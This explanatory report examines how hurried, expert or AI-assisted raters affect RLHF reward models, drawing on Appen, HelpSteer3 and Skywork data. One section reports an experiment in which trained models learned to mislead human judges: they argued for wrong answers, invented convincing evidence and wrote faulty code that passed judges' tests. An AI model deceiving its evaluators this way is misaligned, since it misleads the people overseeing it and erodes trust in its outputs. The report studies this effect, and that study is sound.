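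Taking a majority vote improves accuracy only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer sounds so confident that each rater judges it correctly only 40% of the time, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The majority verdict of five raters is then right 32% of the time, and that of 25 raters only 15% of the time.

The same distinction applies inside the reward model, which pools choices across many similar pairs even if each pair has only one rating. If careful raters would prefer A to B 90% of the time, the reward model learns under the Bradley-Terry formula to score A higher by ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. If random errors flip 20% of the labels, A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the learned gap shrinks to ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05.

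Raters would have to be very careless to flip 20% of the labels. Half of all random choices match the one a careful rater would have made, so 40% of the ratings would have to be random. The reward model would still favour answer A, though by less than half as much. Training would then push the language model less strongly towards answers like A, and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model would hold it back more.

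Now suppose that 60% of raters, in their haste, choose B because it is more fluent. The learned gap becomes ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41, so the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. Training then encourages the language model to produce more answers of that kind. Errors that raters share, such as favoring fluent mistakes, can therefore reverse the training signal, whereas random clicking mostly weakens it.

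### What training on flawed judgments can do

Wen and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to exploit such weaknesses. They trained models with three sources of reward, then had people judge the models' outputs from before and after training. For the programming tasks, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after |
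|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on judgments made without a time limit | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; reward model trained on public votes between chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming; reward for passing two very simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models had barely become more accurate. On the reading questions, the trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a judge wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for correctness, its accuracy improved and it misled people far less often. This is good evidence that flaws in the reward caused much of the problem.

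The experiment supports the raters' claim that errors in judgment can shape a model, but it doesn't support blaming haste alone. The model in the table's first row learned from judgments people made without a time limit, and it still became more misleading. The programming reward was an automatic imitation of how people check code, not human ratings. The models were also small ones from 2023, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current systems.

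### Google's answer and the missing evidence

Google told Alba in 2023 that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were "by no means the only way" it promoted accuracy. The first statement is true of ordinary RLHF, where ratings are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model. It would also be true if Google used the ratings only to compare versions of Bard. The ratings could still affect the models indirectly in either case, and Google said in the same reply that it collected ratings on a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models".

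The second statement is a stronger defence. If Google had other checks on factual accuracy, those could have corrected or outweighed some of the raters' mistakes. Google didn't say how much weight the ratings carried, so an outsider can't estimate how much damage a bad batch would have done.

No public study appears to measure how accurately Appen's raters judge chatbot answers, or to trace a fault in Bard or any other model to them. Even a developer would find such a fault hard to trace. As Liu and colleagues point out, developers mix data from many people and from AI models in the later stages of training, so they can't judge any one rater's work from the finished model's performance. Google could have trained two otherwise identical models, one on hurried ratings and one on careful ratings of the same answers, and compared their mistakes, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

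## Expert raters and other ways to get better judgments

A developer that distrusts the ratings of hurried generalists can hire experts. These may be people who have a degree in the subject, practise it for a living, or are fluent in a language that the developer's staff don't speak. Rating is also a skill in itself, which involves applying guidelines consistently and not preferring an answer just because it is longer. How much each kind of expertise helps depends on the task.

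Google's instructions for Bard raters mention lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A rater needs no training to check an answer about its dose against the leaflet, but someone with a pharmacology degree might spot an implausible number without looking it up, and a doctor who prescribes the drug is more likely to notice when the dose doesn't suit the patient.

To judge a joke in Japanese, a rater has to catch the pun and know how rude the phrasing is. A native speaker who left school at 16 will probably do this better than a foreign professor of linguistics. But even native speakers can disagree about whether a joke is funny without either being wrong.

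Suppose a chatbot refuses to help someone take twice their prescribed dose. A doctor can judge whether the refusal was medically sensible, but no qualification makes someone an expert on whether its tone should be brisk or apologetic. If the developer has a house style, the best rater is someone who has learned it. To learn whether users find the refusal patronising, the developer has to ask many of them.

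### When expertise matters

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) attributes such differences to the role a rater plays. Raters may extend the developer's own judgment to cases its staff have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have the authority to decide, because they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to respect their decisions.

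Coyne treats the accuracy of a drug dose as a question of factual evidence, and offensiveness as a question of community standards. Style is mostly for the developer to decide, since it has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. By this reasoning, the tone of a refusal is largely the developer's choice, while judging a Japanese joke requires evidence about what Japanese speakers find funny. Political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, are better treated as a question of authority, meaning who has the right to decide. A political scientist may know more about that election than a bus driver, but has no greater right to decide whether the chatbot discusses it.

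The case for using experts is therefore strongest when a question has a factual answer. Coyne's reason for relying on raters about doses is that developers know no more about doses than the raters do. But a generalist who has three minutes and looks nothing up may know no more than the developer, in which case their rating provides little evidence.

The roles also call for different checks. If raters are meant to extend the developer's judgment, it can test them on questions it has already answered. OpenAI's researchers did something similar in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against a rater who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In a survey of what people find offensive, the same rule would remove some of the people whose views the developer wanted to learn. Agreement between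 raters is a good sign when they are checking a drug dose, but not when they are judging a joke. If Japanese speakers split 60 to 40 on a joke, a majority vote would discard the disagreement that the developer needs to know about.

Raters need to have their role explained to them. OpenAI asked its raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this left them unsure whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Such confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree. The Bard raters had a similar problem, because they couldn't tell whether a rating concerned tone or accuracy. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for accuracy, style and other qualities, with suitable raters for each. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts when the qualities conflict.

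### The shift to expert raters

Appen claims on its sales page for expert ratings that ordinary crowd feedback can't establish whether a diagnosis is sound, a legal argument is correct or a financial model is valid. It offers specialists in 50 fields and says it checks their credentials and tests whether they can judge answers. Appen offers no measurements to support its claim, which promotes what is presumably a more expensive service. The claim is also awkward for Appen because its generalist raters were working on Bard when Google's raters had to judge answers about medication.

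Appen's recent projects suggest that customers are buying such work. In Appen's May 2026 address to shareholders, chief executive Ryan Kolln described a project in which people checked a coding model's output for security flaws and other errors. The customer had expanded the project several times since the first quarter. In another project, specialists corrected errors in 1,000 AI-generated items across 20 fields. In August Appen reported new work in coding, science, finance and robotics, but outside China the new work hadn't yet made up for the decline in older kinds of work. Appen doesn't say how much of its revenue comes from expert work.

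Newer suppliers have built their business on expert raters. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg connect rising sales at Mercor and Handshake with AI companies' demand for lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade answers. Sacra, an investment research firm, names Surge AI and Scale AI as Mercor's closest competitors. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still hiring specialists in 2025, directly or through suppliers. Writing for investors in *Mercor*, Kim (2026) dismisses platforms like Appen as ones that "offer volume but lack expertise". Appen's coding project is a reason to doubt that it lacks expertise, but Kim's comment does show the reputation the company has to overcome.

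In September 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI laid off at least 500 people who worked on data for its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). In the dismissal notice, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), the company said it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors. It promised to immediately expand its specialist team tenfold, as Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* also reported.

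Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported in June that xAI had stopped recruiting specialists, after trying since January to hire accountants, scientists and comedians. xAI's data team still included hundreds of experts a few days later, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Wu and Aji found their 377 raters, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, as Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) confirms. It had stopped taking new customers in July. Amazon gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). One possible reason is that AI had taken over some of the simple tasks, and some workers were using AI to do the tasks they were paid for. The Next Web's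 *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of workers did this. The closure fits a decline in cheap general labour, but it doesn't show that customers hired experts instead.

The difference in pay is large. The figures for individual jobs at Mercor come from the website AI Productivity, a weaker source than the others.

| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
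|---|---|---|
| Google rater at Appen, 2023 | $14–14.50 | Alba; Wong |
| GlobalLogic generalist, 2025 | from $16 | Fraizer |
| GlobalLogic "super rater", 2025 | $20 or more | Fraizer |
| Mercor, labelling for Meta, late 2025 | $16, down from $21 | AI Productivity |
| Mercor, average for experts | above $85 | Sacra |
| Mercor, poet | $150 | AI Productivity |
| Mercor, dermatologist | up to $250 | AI Productivity |

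Most of GlobalLogic's super raters had a master's or a doctorate, so a degree alone doesn't explain the gap. High hourly rates don't guarantee many hours of work. AI Productivity reports that Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to more than 30,000 active contractors, or very roughly $50 each. At $85 an hour, that is about 35 minutes of work a day.

### What specialists' ratings add

HelpSteer3-Preference is a public collection of 40,476 comparisons that Wang and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA assembled to train reward models. Over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them judged each pair of answers independently, on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and explained their choice briefly. They could search the web but not use AI tools. Each subset of the data had its own entry requirement:

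| Subset | Extra requirement for raters | Comparisons | Weighted kappa | RM-Bench score | JudgeBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 18,638 | 0.896 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | 4,918 | 0.894 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | Software engineering experience | 8,857 | 0.897 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | Fluency | 8,063 | 0.857 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

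The last two columns give the accuracy of reward models trained on each subset alone. Both benchmarks test whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The kappa is weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones.

The kappas are very high, partly because Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings of each pair that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those were too far apart. The kappas were calculated after this filtering, so they don't show how often a chemist and a physicist would initially agree. Specialists also agreed no better than generalists, though the specialists may have had harder questions.

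A reward model trained on 4,918 comparisons by people with science degrees was about as good as one trained on 18,638 by generalists, which is the clearest sign that expert raters help. If each specialist rating cost less than about four times as much as a generalist one, using specialists would have been cheaper. This evidence is rough, because the two groups rated different prompts and the same number of generalist comparisons might have done nearly as well.

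On JudgeBench's coding questions, however, the reward model trained on software engineers' ratings scored 54.8%, below the models trained on ratings from generalists (59.5%) and science graduates (66.7%). The gap between the engineers' and generalists' models is only two questions out of 42. Wang and colleagues suspect that the engineers' model scored lower because of the rating instructions, which asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench tests only correctness.

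Specialists' ratings didn't remove the preference for length either. A reward model trained on the general, science and code subsets together picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer.

HelpSteer3 doesn't help with questions about a drug dose, because its raters had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Those include the three fields in which Appen claims that ordinary crowds can't do the job.

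Wu and Aji's experiment remains the better comparison because both groups judged the same answers. But the questions were general, so the raters with master's degrees probably did better because they were more careful or better educated rather than because they knew a particular subject.

### Better help for the same raters

A cheaper remedy may be to give existing raters the means to check an answer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested this by having the same people label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. They then measured how much each set improved a reward model:

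| What the raters had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new ratings | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, with notes and guidelines for each item | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| A full checking procedure, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

An AI model drafted the notes, which included the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain. Under the full procedure, raters had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code. They weren't allowed to leave the decision to the AI.

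The gain of 0.4 could easily be chance, because reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment had differed by up to 0.6 points, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to be explained that way. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of search and AI tools, and the full procedure presumably took longer. The experiment still supports the Google raters' complaint, since the same people gave much more useful ratings when they had to look things up.

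AI tools also create a risk that a rater will ask a chatbot which answer is better and then agree, adding very little human judgment. Wang and colleagues avoided this risk by banning the tools. The Skywork rules prohibit raters from deferring to a chatbot in this way, but a supplier would find it hard to detect.

### AI judges and automatic checks

AI judges replace the human rater in individual comparisons. According to Coyne, early studies found that training on AI feedback worked about as well as training on human feedback, or better, and cost much less. In Liu and colleagues' Skywork work, however, letting AI models filter new comparisons on their own improved the reward model by only 0.1 points. Showing the AI judges similar examples that people had already labelled added another 0.9 points. The researchers then used such examples, along with reward models trained on earlier ratings,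 to filter tens of millions of comparisons without further human labelling.

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much stronger, so the figure of 0.1 probably understates what an AI judge can do now. But current models may share their weaknesses. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini model at its highest setting got every coding comparison right and 87.5% of those in mathematics, but only 67.5% of those that tested knowledge. A far smaller Skywork reward model scored 76.6% on knowledge. A judge can often work out whether a proof holds, but it has to know a drug's usual dose or look it up. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 also favoured its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. Adding more judges of the same family wouldn't correct that.

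People still decide what an AI judge should look for. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the developer writes principles and a model applies them to answers. Coyne treats writing the principles as an extension of the developer's own judgment, and the model's reading of them as a kind of evidence drawn from its training text. In a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to be representative picks the principles instead. For deciding what tone a refusal should take, having people choose principles may be a better use of their time than collecting thousands of separate ratings.

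Some answers can be checked automatically, without human judgment. A program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs generated code against a set of tests. Fatigue and fluent writing don't affect the result. But somebody has to supply the problem, the solution and the tests, and a mistake in any of them will mislead the model every time. Tests that are too simple also cause problems, as Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed. These checks also don't assess how clearly an answer is explained, or the code comments and style that NVIDIA's software engineers had to consider.

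This moves some of the human work from rating answers to building and checking exercises. Appen has followed this shift by selling reinforcement learning environments, sets of tasks on which a model practises and is scored. The 1,000 items its specialists corrected were for such environments. An automatic check could grade answers to the lisinopril question if a pharmacist first wrote down the correct dose for each kind of patient, but nobody can write a comparable test for whether a joke is funny.

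### The case for broad crowds

For the joke, a developer needs many Japanese speakers, and Appen also sells this kind of breadth. Appen told shareholders in 2026 that it had delivered data in about 60 languages for an AI lab's speech model, and that people in several countries had compared AI-generated music for another customer. It also claimed that newer competitors struggle to run global projects. This is also a sales claim, but it is more plausible than Appen's claims about clinical expertise because the company has been collecting speech and language data since 1996.

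In HelpSteer3, the reward model trained on the multilingual raters' judgments scored higher on RM-Bench than a model trained on any other single subset. These raters' extra qualification was fluency. Their model was also less easily swayed by length, with accuracy falling only from 84.7% to 78.3% when the wrong answer was the longer one. Fluency may not be the cause, because these raters worked for a different supplier, Translated, and saw prompts from a different source. Translated's raters also gave more cautious verdicts than Scale AI's, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the suppliers may have trained their raters differently. If so, the choice of supplier can affect a reward model as much as the raters' qualifications do.

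Appen's contractors are people who signed up for online work, so even a large group of them may not be representative. Those in Japan, for example, may be younger or poorer than the Japanese public. Their ratings can still be useful evidence of what Japanese speakers like, especially if the developer weights them by age and region. Coyne notes that people in a particular situation may foresee harms that outsiders miss. For a developer looking for such harms, including raters from many backgrounds, even in small numbers, matters more than matching the population's proportions.

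Getting ratings that represent the public is harder. By Coyne's standard, the raters would have to be a random or representative sample, and the developer would have to accept decisions it disliked. Cohere's program at Appen, with 200 raters chosen for their experience with language models, was never meant to represent the public. If a developer advertises the judgment of a global crowd but uses test questions to remove everyone who disagrees with its staff, it keeps control of the result while appearing to share responsibility for it.
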